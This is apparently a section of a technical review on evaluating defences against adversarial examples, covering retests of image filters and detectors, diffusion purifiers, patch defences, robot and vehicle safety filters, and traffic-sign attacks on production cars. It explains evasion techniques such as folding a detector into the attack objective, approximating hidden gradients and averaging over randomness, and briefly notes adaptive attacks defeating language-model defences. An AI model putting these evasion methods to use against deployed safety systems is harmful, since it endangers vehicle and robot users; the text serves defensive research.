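A held-out attack is one that the designer never uses in training or tuning. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, show how to test programs that classify text against such attacks systematically. They attack the text with simple changes, such as shuffling letters or deleting vowels. In one set of tests, they train and test on the same kind of change, and they call the results an unrealistic upper bound because a defender would have to know the attack in advance. In another, they train on every kind of change except the one in the test. Overall, they find that such training restores only part of the lost performance under realistic conditions.

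An attack held out of training can still be weak. Eger and Benz make their changes at random, without regard to the program under test. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, AMAD was a held-out attack for both the MC-trained and the MR-trained controllers, and it caused no cost in either on four of the six tasks. The MR attack, which was also unfamiliar to the MC-trained controllers, caused costs of 5 to 13 in them on three of those four tasks. A useful held-out attack therefore has to be at least as strong as the ones used in training, and preferably different in kind, as the demonstration-guided attack is. The tester should optimise it afresh against each finished system. A designer who changes the system in response to the result needs a new held-out attack for the next test.

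Apart from those for MetaDrive's speed filter, the results above come from systems without a shield, so how far they apply to shielded systems is partly a matter of judgement. I expect that an action shield with only a threshold to tune would fit its training attack less closely than these controllers did, and that a learned input filter would fit its training attack about as closely. A separate action shield might also stop some of the MR attacks, since the same false reading would have to make the controller choose an unsafe action and make the shield allow it, but none of these experiments tested that.

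## Image filters and detectors retested with attacks built for them

Learned input filters have a much longer test record in image classification than in robotics. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked published filters and detectors, without changing them, using more knowledge or more effort than the designers had used. Because the defence stays the same, any drop in its score is due to the attacker. Nearly all of these tests count wrong labels on single images, so they measure how often perception fails, not how often a vehicle crashes.

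### SHIELD and its retest

SHIELD (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, *Shield*, 2018) is an input filter based on JPEG, the common format for compressing photographs. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. An attacker's changes tend to be fine-grained, so the rounding removes many of them. SHIELD compresses each block at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random. Four networks, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of those qualities, then vote on the label.

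Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Their attacker had full access to an ordinary network of the same design but didn't know about the compression. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255, the attack cut the undefended network's accuracy from 75.59 to 18.40 per cent. SHIELD scored 59.29 per cent on the same attacked pictures, 16.3 points below the undefended network's score on clean ones. The filter itself accounts for about 3.5 of those points, since SHIELD scored 72.11 per cent with no attack.

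The filter looked even better against two other attacks. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, accuracy was 10 per cent without a defence and 72 per cent with SHIELD. But JPEG compression alone, at its mildest setting (quality 100), raised it to 74 per cent. Das and colleagues had set the attack to stop as soon as the picture was barely misclassified, so almost any disturbance could restore the correct label. The result shows how fragile the attacked pictures were, and many filters would have done about as well. Against the fast gradient sign method, which didn't stop at that point, the same compression recovered only 44 per cent.

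A year later, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) attacked SHIELD again in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Five of the six researchers had worked on SHIELD, so they had no obvious motive to make it look weak. They attacked 1,000 photographs using projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a budget of 16 brightness levels. To get a usable gradient, they replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, averaged over the four JPEG qualities, and averaged the four networks' scores instead of counting votes. They then varied how much the attacker knew.

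| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The networks' design only | 38.1% |
| Also the filter and its settings; trains four substitute networks | 21.4% |
| The filter, and the weights of one of SHIELD's four networks | 20.3% |
| The filter, and the weights of all four networks | 1.7% |

Knowing about the filter helped attackers a lot, even without access to any of SHIELD's networks. An attacker who trained one substitute network reduced SHIELD's accuracy to 30.3 per cent, and one who trained four reduced it to 21.4 per cent. Cornelius and colleagues point out that keeping the filter secret may not be practical, because there are few enough known defences for an attacker to try them all.

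The attack also aimed to make the system choose the label it rated least likely. It succeeded on 64.3 per cent of the pictures when the attacker knew everything, and on none when the attacker had to use substitute networks. Cornelius and colleagues found that training the four networks separately from scratch lowered the success rate from 64.3 to 48.9 per cent, and they present this as a way to make SHIELD more robust. But the new version's accuracy under attack was 2.2 per cent, against 1.7 for the original, which is no real improvement on 1,000 pictures, so the change helps only if the attacker needs one specific error.

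The attacker's knowledge of the defence doesn't explain the whole difference between the 59 per cent of 2018 and the 1.7 per cent of 2019. The retest also used a stronger optimiser and four times the budget, and it removed a step that the original paper had not presented as part of the defence. Cornelius noticed that his attacked pictures fooled his own copy of SHIELD but not the published code, and traced the discrepancy to a setting that cropped every picture to its centre. The designers had left it on by accident during testing, and their attacks hadn't allowed for it. Further experiments showed that the cropping accounted for a significant part of the published robustness. The comparison within the table avoids these problems because every row with an attack uses the same optimiser, budget and defence.

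### Leaving the detector out of the objective

The first large retest was *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object).

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors with an attacker who didn't know that a detector was there. Six turned out to be much less effective than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a better attack on the classifier. One detector, which examined the network's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and raised a false alarm on 28 per cent of ordinary pictures. On a camera taking ten pictures a second, that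 would be nearly three false alarms a second.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier at once. Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the two as a single network with an extra category, "adversarial". If F_i(x) is the classifier's score for category i, and D(x) is above zero when the detector raises an alarm, the extra category gets the score

(D(x) + 1) × max F_i(x), with the maximum over the ordinary categories.

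If the highest ordinary score is positive, "adversarial" scores highest only when D(x) is above zero. The attacker can then run a standard attack on the combined network, aimed at an ordinary category. Any picture that gets this label has also passed the detector. The formula matters because a score that varies too widely is hard for an optimiser to follow. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious formula often makes a detector appear far stronger than it is.

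With objectives of this kind, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Evading the detector that watched the inner layers took changes 34 per cent larger than before, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner also evaded one detector without using its weights. They trained a copy on separate data and attacked the copy, and 98 per cent of the resulting pictures also fooled the original.

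One detector failed for a reason unrelated to optimisation. It used a statistical summary of the pixels, and it worked well on the digits because existing attacks slightly lightened their almost entirely black border. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector found no difference between natural and attacked images.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on three combined defences. Two had parts designed to work together, and the third joined independently proposed detectors. The combined defences were not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts.

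### Hidden gradients and unaveraged randomness

Filters cause a different difficulty. Suppose JPEG rounds a value of 3.4 to 3. Raising the value to 3.45 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, even though raising it past 3.5 would change the output to 4. An optimiser that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow, although the network behind the filter is as easy to fool as before.

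Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an approximate guide is enough. Let g be the filter and f the network. Their method runs the picture through the real filter, calculates the network's gradient at the filtered picture, and uses this to change the original:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The calculation treats the filter as if it did nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, but a filter's output usually resembles its input, so the errors are small enough for the attack to succeed over many steps. This is one form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues used to beat JPEG and several other image-cleaning filters. The designers had reported more than 60 per cent accuracy for the strongest of these, and the attack reduced it to zero. Das and colleagues mention BPDA in the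 SHIELD paper as a possible way round JPEG but didn't test it.

Random filters mislead testers in another way. One of the retested defences resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at random on a blank background. An attack fitted to one size and position often fails at the next. The designers tried attacks fitted to a small set of fixed arrangements, and their strongest left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. They dismissed a broader search as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new random arrangements at each step and followed the average gradient,

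(1/k) Σ ∇f(t_j(x)), summed over k random transformations t_j.

Accuracy fell to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging ten samples per step was enough to defeat another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it against an attack with a single step and a single sample.

Some filters hide the gradient behind a long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural pictures look like, to rebuild each picture into a more probable one. Calculating a gradient back through the rebuilding process is slow and tends to give numbers too small to use. Its designers thought this made attacks that use the gradient unlikely, and reported 46 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the rebuilding step when calculating the gradient,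 and reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed without a proof that they could withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

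### Designers who ran their own adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had already been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. In most cases the defended network ended up no better than an undefended one.

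Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had used attacks whose objective could be fully met without fooling the system. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Typically, Tramèr and colleagues found the one or two parts that a complicated defence depended on and wrote an objective for those. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that this kind of test can't be automated.

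Their results show that, since 2017, a paper's claim to have tested a defence against adaptive attacks has been of little use to readers unless the paper also explains how the testers fitted the attack to the defence and what else they tried. In 2017, the lack of such a claim was a good reason to doubt a defence.

### Defences that adapt while running

Other defences make adjustments for each picture they classify. Some adjust the picture until an auxiliary network scores it as more natural, and others adjust the classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. All nine were less accurate under attack than their designers had reported. The drops ranged from about 5 percentage points to 52, with a median of 13. In the largest, accuracy fell from the reported 65 per cent to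 13 per cent.

Croce and colleagues also tested the network underneath each defence on its own, which many designers of combined systems don't do properly. One defence had a reported accuracy of 79.2 per cent but scored 66.6 when retested. The network without the defence also scored 66.6, so all the real robustness came from the network. Four other defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The remaining four improved on networks with little or no robustness, three of them by less than 6 points. The fourth, a purifier, raised accuracy from zero to 33.7 per cent, a substantial gain but well below its reported 69.7. It took 176 times as long as the bare network to process a picture, which would rule it out for most vehicles.

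A transferred attack can go wrong without anyone noticing, as happened with one of the nine defences. Its designers attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack, a standard suite, and fed the results to the defended system, which scored 60.9 per cent. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it can't find a successful change, and the underlying network was robust, so most of the pictures were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred pictures that an optimiser had altered as harmfully as it could, whether or not they fooled the underlying network. The defended system then scored 52.2 per cent, slightly below the underlying network's 53.9 per cent without the defence.

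These defences adapt to each picture but follow a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule can run it on their own computer and treat the whole process as one slow filter. Other defences adapt to the attacker. Many attackers can't see inside a system, so they send thousands of slightly different pictures and watch when the label changes. A defence that stores past queries can detect a stream of near-identical ones and refuse them, give misleading answers or block the account. The attacker can respond by spacing out the queries or spreading them over many accounts.

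Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. A defence that keeps learning complicates this definition because its state will change during the attack, so the tester has to specify the rule by which it learns.

When a designer trains a defence and an attacker against each other, the final failure rate measures the defence only against that attacker, so it is a lower bound on the worst case. To estimate the worst case better, the tester has to fix the defence's learning rule, then train new attackers from scratch while the defence keeps adapting under that rule. Freezing the defence's current state would test a different system from the one intended for use.

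Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take this game-like view in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023, revised 2025), using reinforcement learning to train attacks and defences both separately and together. They find that controlling the system's answers is essential alongside strengthening the network, but that adaptive attackers can evade these controls, so the controls must adapt too.

Athalye and colleagues object to tests that limit an attacker's computing time, because a defence that merely takes longer to attack isn't more robust. A limit on queries is more defensible if the operator can enforce it, as with a paid online service. Such a limit is often irrelevant for a drone or aircraft, because an attacker who owns the same model can send it as many pictures as they like without leaving a record on the one being attacked.

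### Purifiers and detectors since 2025

The most prominent recent filters are diffusion purifiers. They add enough random noise to a picture to mask the attacker's changes, then use an image-generating network to remove the noise in many small steps. Because the calculation is long and involves randomness at every stage, a weak test is very likely to make these filters look more effective than they are.

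The simplest form of BPDA, which ignores the filter when computing the gradient, isn't enough to test diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how various filters change clean pictures. JPEG and blurring leave them nearly unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the filter. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures considerably, and ignoring them gives a poor gradient. A purifier that survives this attack may therefore still be weak, so testers need the full gradient through every step, averaged over the noise.

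Estimates of how well diffusion defences work fell when researchers began to calculate the full gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that earlier work had overestimated the gains from diffusion, and cites one revised estimate of 45.83 per cent accuracy under attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents a new purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences and that projected gradient descent with averaging is more effective. It nonetheless uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results are comparable with those for adversarially trained networks. This is reasonable for ranking defences, but it is a poor way to estimate their accuracy in the worst case.

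The main obstacle to thorough testing is now the computation it requires. *NADD* (2026), which introduces another new purifier, averaged 20 random samples at each step of its adaptive attacks. This took so much computation that the test covered only 512 pictures, which leaves a margin of about 4 points either way on an accuracy near 50 per cent. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a deliberately weakened purifier with nine diffusion steps, which occupied two high-end processors for two days. The attack started from 64 correctly classified pictures and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1 per cent, or nine pictures, after 100 rounds. With so few pictures, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 per cent, and the purifier's randomness causes some pictures to be misclassified even without an attack. Testing a full-strength purifier thoroughly would take much more computation,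 so some current scores may be high only because nobody has devoted enough computation to a better attack.

Work on adversarial patches has a similar gap between ready-made and purpose-built attacks. A patch is a printed pattern that can, for example, stop an object detector from detecting the person carrying it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences on 94 kinds of patch in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false detections. The patches lowered the undefended average to 30.7. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9. Their lowest scores for any combination of patch and detector differed more, at 55.8, 41.0 and 46.9 respectively.

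The patches in that comparison targeted only the object detectors. Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences themselves and found that most were vulnerable. SAC, which had averaged 60.9, was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender, a diffusion-based defence, lost less than NutNet, although it had scored 20 points lower on the original patches.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a large, complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to randomness. These explanations are reason for caution, because both properties misled testers in 2018. PAD may be robust, or an attack that handles its gradients better may defeat it. The explanation for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is more convincing. They look for features that patches seem to need in order to work, such as an unusually dense, disordered texture, so an attacker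 who suppresses the feature makes the patch less effective. However, neither defence was strong to begin with. They averaged 57 and 59 on the ready-made patches, and their lowest scores were 6 and 19.

Detectors for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, are at an earlier stage. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) criticises earlier work for often not testing detectors on the latest attacks and for tending to use fixed data sets. It tests its own detector on two recent strong attacks and some changes of data set. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on pictures made with projected gradient descent and tests it, without retraining, on four other attacks. The detector did well on all four, which is good evidence that it hadn't just learned to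 spot the traces of one method. But an attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it, and the detectors of 2017 also did well until somebody included them in the attack's objective. The paper rightly treats detector-aware attacks as a separate test.

The pattern extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of the defences they examined by tailoring their attacks to each one.

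### Defences that held, and the choice of targets

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up when retested. Both used adversarial training, which trains the network itself on attacked pictures and adds no filter. The better known one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove its designers' claims. The other scored 15 per cent at half that limit, close to the 16 per cent its designers had reported after running a strong attack of their own. Adding a filter could make an adversarially trained network less accurate under attack. One filter recoded pixel values, and its designers claimed 80 per cent accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The retest measured 30 per cent, well below adversarial training alone, because they had trained the combination against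 a weak attack.

Certified defences also hold when their assumptions are met. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which compares the boxes drawn by an ordinary object detector with evidence from a second system built to resist patches. If the second system finds signs of an object that no box accounts for, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. Its designers proved that it withstands certain patches that hide objects, and it lowers ordinary performance by less than 1 per cent. If a vehicle responded to these alarms by stopping, they would count towards the stuck rate.

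The certified defences score lower than some uncertified ones in ordinary tests. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one patch of a known type, DetectorGuard scored 68.5 and another certified defence, ObjectSeeker, 69.2. NutNet and PAD, which have no certificate, scored about 87. An operator who expected only that patch would choose NutNet, but one who expected an attacker to study the system would have to weigh its 18-point lead on a familiar patch against a guarantee that covers unfamiliar ones, provided they stay within the assumed size and number.

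Few defences survived retesting, which raises the question of whether the retesters chose easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, whatever they contained, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met their criteria. Both rules left little room for choosing weak defences. Tramèr and colleagues looked for defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as another. They state that they published the results for all the defences they initially selected. Croce and colleagues describe their nine defences as a representative variety, which is harder to check.

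Two other kinds of selection are more worrying. A researcher who tries to break a defence and fails has little to publish, so defences that survive are probably under-reported. Conferences also favour high scores, some of which come from weak tests, so retesting accepted papers should find more inflated claims than retesting all papers written. The failure rate is 39 out of 41 if every defence that scored below its claims counts as a failure. For both reasons, this rate overstates how often a randomly chosen defence would fail. It also counts a 5-point correction the same as a total collapse.

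A successful attack still proves that a defence's accuracy under attack is no higher than the attack left it, whatever the reason for choosing that target. The fairest sample, from the 2018 conference, included six defences that altered the input or tried to detect attacks. Attacks defeated all six, although one, which rebuilt handwritten digits with a generative model, still classified 55 per cent correctly. A large drop in accuracy under a purpose-built attack is therefore the outcome to plan for when a new input filter has been tested only by its designers.

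## Tests on simulated robots, real robots and vehicles

An attack that fools a detector does not always change how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the vehicle when the test included tracking, planning and control. It also cites patches on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to run the whole system, so that each action affects the next camera image.

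Whole-system tests also show whether errors accumulate over time. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, updates its steering ten times a second and can turn its rudder by at most 12 degrees. By its equations, full rudder for a tenth of a second turns the nose by 1.2 degrees, so one misread image barely affects the aircraft's path. Starting on the centre line, the aircraft would need about 4.5 seconds of full rudder, or 45 images, to reach the edge of the runway 10 metres away, and the attacker would have to sustain the error for that long while the view changes.

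Driving simulators often report route completion, the share of a route that the car finishes, but a car that freezes at a junction can get the same score as one that drives into a wall. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also counts collisions, departures from the road and drifts off the route, which are failures in the sense used for shields. It separately counts blocked cars, which are stuck rather than failed.

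### From altered pixels to possible positions

Rober and colleagues built GUARDIAN, a safety filter for systems whose cameras may be under attack. It assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The true image must then lie within ε of the one that arrived, and a verification tool called CROWN calculates limits on what the network could output for any image in that range. The filter widens these limits by e, the largest error the network makes on unaltered images, which engineers have to establish beforehand. The result is a set that contains the aircraft's true state:

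X = [lowest possible estimate − e, highest possible estimate + e].

Suppose the network places the aircraft 6 metres left of the line, but its output for images in the range could be anything from 4 to 9 metres. If e is half a metre, the filter has to allow for every position from 3.5 to 9.5 metres.

To judge a command, the filter uses a function V that engineers compute in advance by a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The method treats safety as a game between the steering and the worst possible disturbances, such as gusts. If V is zero or more at a given state, some way of steering will keep the aircraft on the runway from there, whatever the disturbances do. The filter accepts a command u if

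min V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0, over every state s in X and every disturbance d,

where f gives the next state. Otherwise it substitutes the command for which this minimum is highest.

Rober and colleagues prove that an aircraft which starts safe stays safe under any alteration within ε, so their guarantee doesn't depend on which attack is chosen. The proof needs a single steering direction that helps in all the dangerous states in the set. No such direction would exist if the set reached both edges of the runway. The size of the set depends on the image, so the system has to check as it runs that the set is small enough.

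In the taxiing test, the attacker used projected gradient descent with ε at 0.021, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without a filter, the aircraft left the runway. With GUARDIAN, it stayed on the runway from the same starting position, although the set of possible positions extended past the edge for about 3 metres of travel. The filter responded with full right rudder, which was the safe direction for every position in the set.

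Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 paths, and all of them stayed on the runway. Only the aircraft's true starting position and the disturbances varied between paths, while the commands and the sets of possible positions stayed the same. The simulations thoroughly check the theorem in one encounter, but they do not test against 100,000 different attacks.

In a second task, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attacker altered the distances so that the vehicle seemed closer to the middle of its circular route, which made it drift outwards. An ordinary reachability filter, which assumes the estimated position is correct, didn't keep the vehicle within its permitted area. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 40 runs shown, 20 for each of two landmark layouts, and kept it further from the boundary where the measurements were easier to corrupt.

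The attacker had full access to the network and pushed its estimate towards a chosen false position. The attacks did not take the filter into account, so they were not adaptive attacks on the whole system. This matters less than it would for an uncertified filter, because the proof covers every attack within ε. An adaptive attacker could still look for images that make the set too large for the proof to apply, or that trigger needless full-rudder turns. Rober and colleagues don't report how often either would happen.

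The GUARDIAN paper compares its filter with three others on a system whose state is a single number. The measurement error was constant and wasn't optimised against any of the filters. With an error of 0.1, one of the three let the system leave the safe region, and the other two were more cautious than GUARDIAN. All three did worse when the error doubled.

The taxiing images were also small, at 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values, compared with 216,000 values in the taxiing system with a 100-layer network. GUARDIAN took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available, but a larger network would need more time and might give looser limits.

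### A real drone with falsified sensors

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) also plan for every possible state, and they tested their filter on a real quadrotor. Their attacker can control only a limited number of sensors but can replace the readings from those sensors with anything. The filter leaves out each possible group of compromised sensors in turn. If the recent readings from the remaining sensors agree with one another and with the commands the drone received, the filter keeps the position they imply. The command it chooses must be safe for every position it has kept.

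Suppose one sensor places the drone 5 metres from a virtual fence and another places it 1 metre away. If both sensors' histories are plausible, the filter has to allow for the fence being 1 metre away. When no command is safe for every plausible position, the drone receives a command to stop, which is its equivalent of getting stuck.

Tan and colleagues used software to inject preset attacks while a drone was flying. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the permitted area under some of them, while the secure filter kept it inside or brought it back. Because the attacks were preset, these flights mainly show that the method works on real hardware with noisy sensors. The claim that it protects against other attacks rests on the proof, which assumes that a safe command always exists and that the attacker controls few enough sensors.

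The drone had two readings of each horizontal position and speed. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who falsified both readings of the same position, because the drone's position can't be determined from speed alone. A false GPS signal could falsify both readings if both came from GPS.

### Noise and delay on a simulated humanoid

GUARDIAN and the secure filter assume that the attacker is limited, whereas most safety filters for robots assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when that information is poor in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. They used SPARK, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safety filters on humanoid robots, and chose a task in which a Unitree G1 robot reaches for a goal among stationary obstacles.

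Among the filters, the potential field method (PFM) pushes the robot away from obstacles as if by a repulsive force. The sliding mode algorithm (SMA) reacts when the robot approaches a safety boundary. The safe set algorithm (SSA) and its variant, the sublevel safe set algorithm (SSS), choose commands that lower a danger score when it reaches its limit. A control barrier function (CBF) also restricts how quickly the robot may approach that limit, even when the robot is still far from it.

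Ghosh and colleagues ran two tests in which they left the simulated world unchanged and corrupted only the distances that reached the filter. In the first they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, and in the second they delayed the distances by up to 10 steps. Each run lasted 2,000 steps. They also ran a third test with accurate distances but more obstacles. The table gives the number of steps the robot spent in collision in the third test and describes the results of the first two, for which they published charts.

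| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles | With noise | With delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 | Fairly stable | Similar to most others |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 | Fairly stable | Similar to most others |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 | Moderately worse as noise rose | Similar to most others |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 | Comparatively safe | Most collisions at long delays |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 | Much worse at low and medium noise | Fewest collisions |

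Noise harmed PFM more than any other filter, but PFM had the fewest collisions under delay. With accurate distances, CBF did best among 15 obstacles and SMA did best among 30. An engineer who chooses a filter based on one of these conditions could easily pick one that does badly in another.

None of the disturbances was optimised against a filter, so the rankings come from static tests, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. An attacker would make every distance look too long, whereas random noise can even make a filter more cautious. If ten parts of the robot are equally far from an obstacle and each distance has independent noise of 0.10, the smallest reading will be about 0.15 too low on average, and a filter that responds to the smallest reading will keep the robot further away.

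The collision counts are hard to interpret. A count of 646 steps in collision could mean one long contact or hundreds of brief ones. Three of the five filters spent fewer steps in collision when there were 30 obstacles than when there were 15, which suggests that the layout or luck mattered as much as crowding. Some runs also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, meaning that the filter had found no acceptable command. Ghosh and colleagues didn't count these messages, so there is no measure of how often the filters got stuck to compare with the collision counts.

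### Attacks on the robot's goals

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, attacked seven safety filters for the same robot, including CBF, SSA and SSS, without interfering with its perception. The attacker knows the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's original task, and can rehearse in a simulator. During the attack, they can only ask the robot to do a task, through the same interface that ordinary users have.

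The robot can carry out either the errand or the original task safely on its own, but the errand leaves it in a position from which the filter can't get it through the original task. In one case, SSA activated as the robot's arm approached an obstacle, but its settings required too weak a correction, and momentum carried the arm into the obstacle. A setting that required a stronger correction prevented the collision. When Bao and colleagues raised that setting further, the filter required more than the joints could deliver and could no longer find an acceptable command.

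The researchers found successful attacks on all seven filters in simulation and reproduced one scenario for each filter on a real Unitree G1. They selected scenarios that were already vulnerable, and in one experiment they also chose where to put the obstacle. The results therefore show that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

CBF and SSS were fairly stable under Ghosh and colleagues' noise, but both failed when Bao and colleagues attacked the goals. That attack left out the robot's perception software, so it doesn't show how the filters would cope with false distances. But they failed even with accurate information, so better perception alone can't make them safe.

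Bao and colleagues note as one weakness that the filters choose each command without checking whether a safe one will be available later. GUARDIAN's function V includes that check, but the work of computing V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Rober and colleagues' aircraft has three state variables, while a humanoid has at least one for every joint.

### When other parts of a car overrule the network

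Driving software that wasn't designed for security can stop an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. The attacker had a copy of each program's neural network and could place a printed patch in the scene, but knew nothing about the rest of the software.

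Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. On TCP, a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting had no effect, so a tester who tried only that patch would have concluded that TCP was robust. Wong and colleagues also switched off lighting effects on the patch, which is impossible with a printed one.

Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT off course changed the networks' predictions but not where the cars went. Both programs have a rule that takes over when the network's planned path points too far from the next GPS target. When Wong and colleagues disabled the rule, the patch steered TCP out of its lane. NEAT still stayed in its lane, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering.

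They also replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the cars left their lanes only when the rule was off. This is a useful test of a shield because the result doesn't depend on how strong the patch is. It still isn't the worst case, because the rule tolerates small deviations. An attacker who knew about the rule could try to steer the car gradually out of its lane without triggering it.

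The GPS rule works like an action shield, though its designers meant it to correct ordinary errors. It offered no protection against the stopping patches. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the perception system of one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on production cars in general. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands. The manufacturers don't publish their networks, so the researchers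 optimised the stickers against two public networks and then used the same stickers on the cars.

Each car recognised stop signs, speed limit signs or both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transferred attacks in the original papers.

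| Attack | Success when transferred, in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE had by far the best laboratory score and had already fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the worst laboratory score but fooled one of the cars completely. A tester who picked one attack based on the laboratory results would probably have picked FTE and declared all four cars safe.

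Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason for the low success rate was memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still remembered it a minute later if they hadn't yet driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack works in each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

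chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x at 0.5 and m at 5, these are 3 and 97 per cent. A laboratory score averaged over all camera frames would be 50 per cent for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks with full access to the network. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, SIB's from 87.1 to 45.1 and FTE's from 47.5 to 5.2. The average success rate of transferred attacks fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent.

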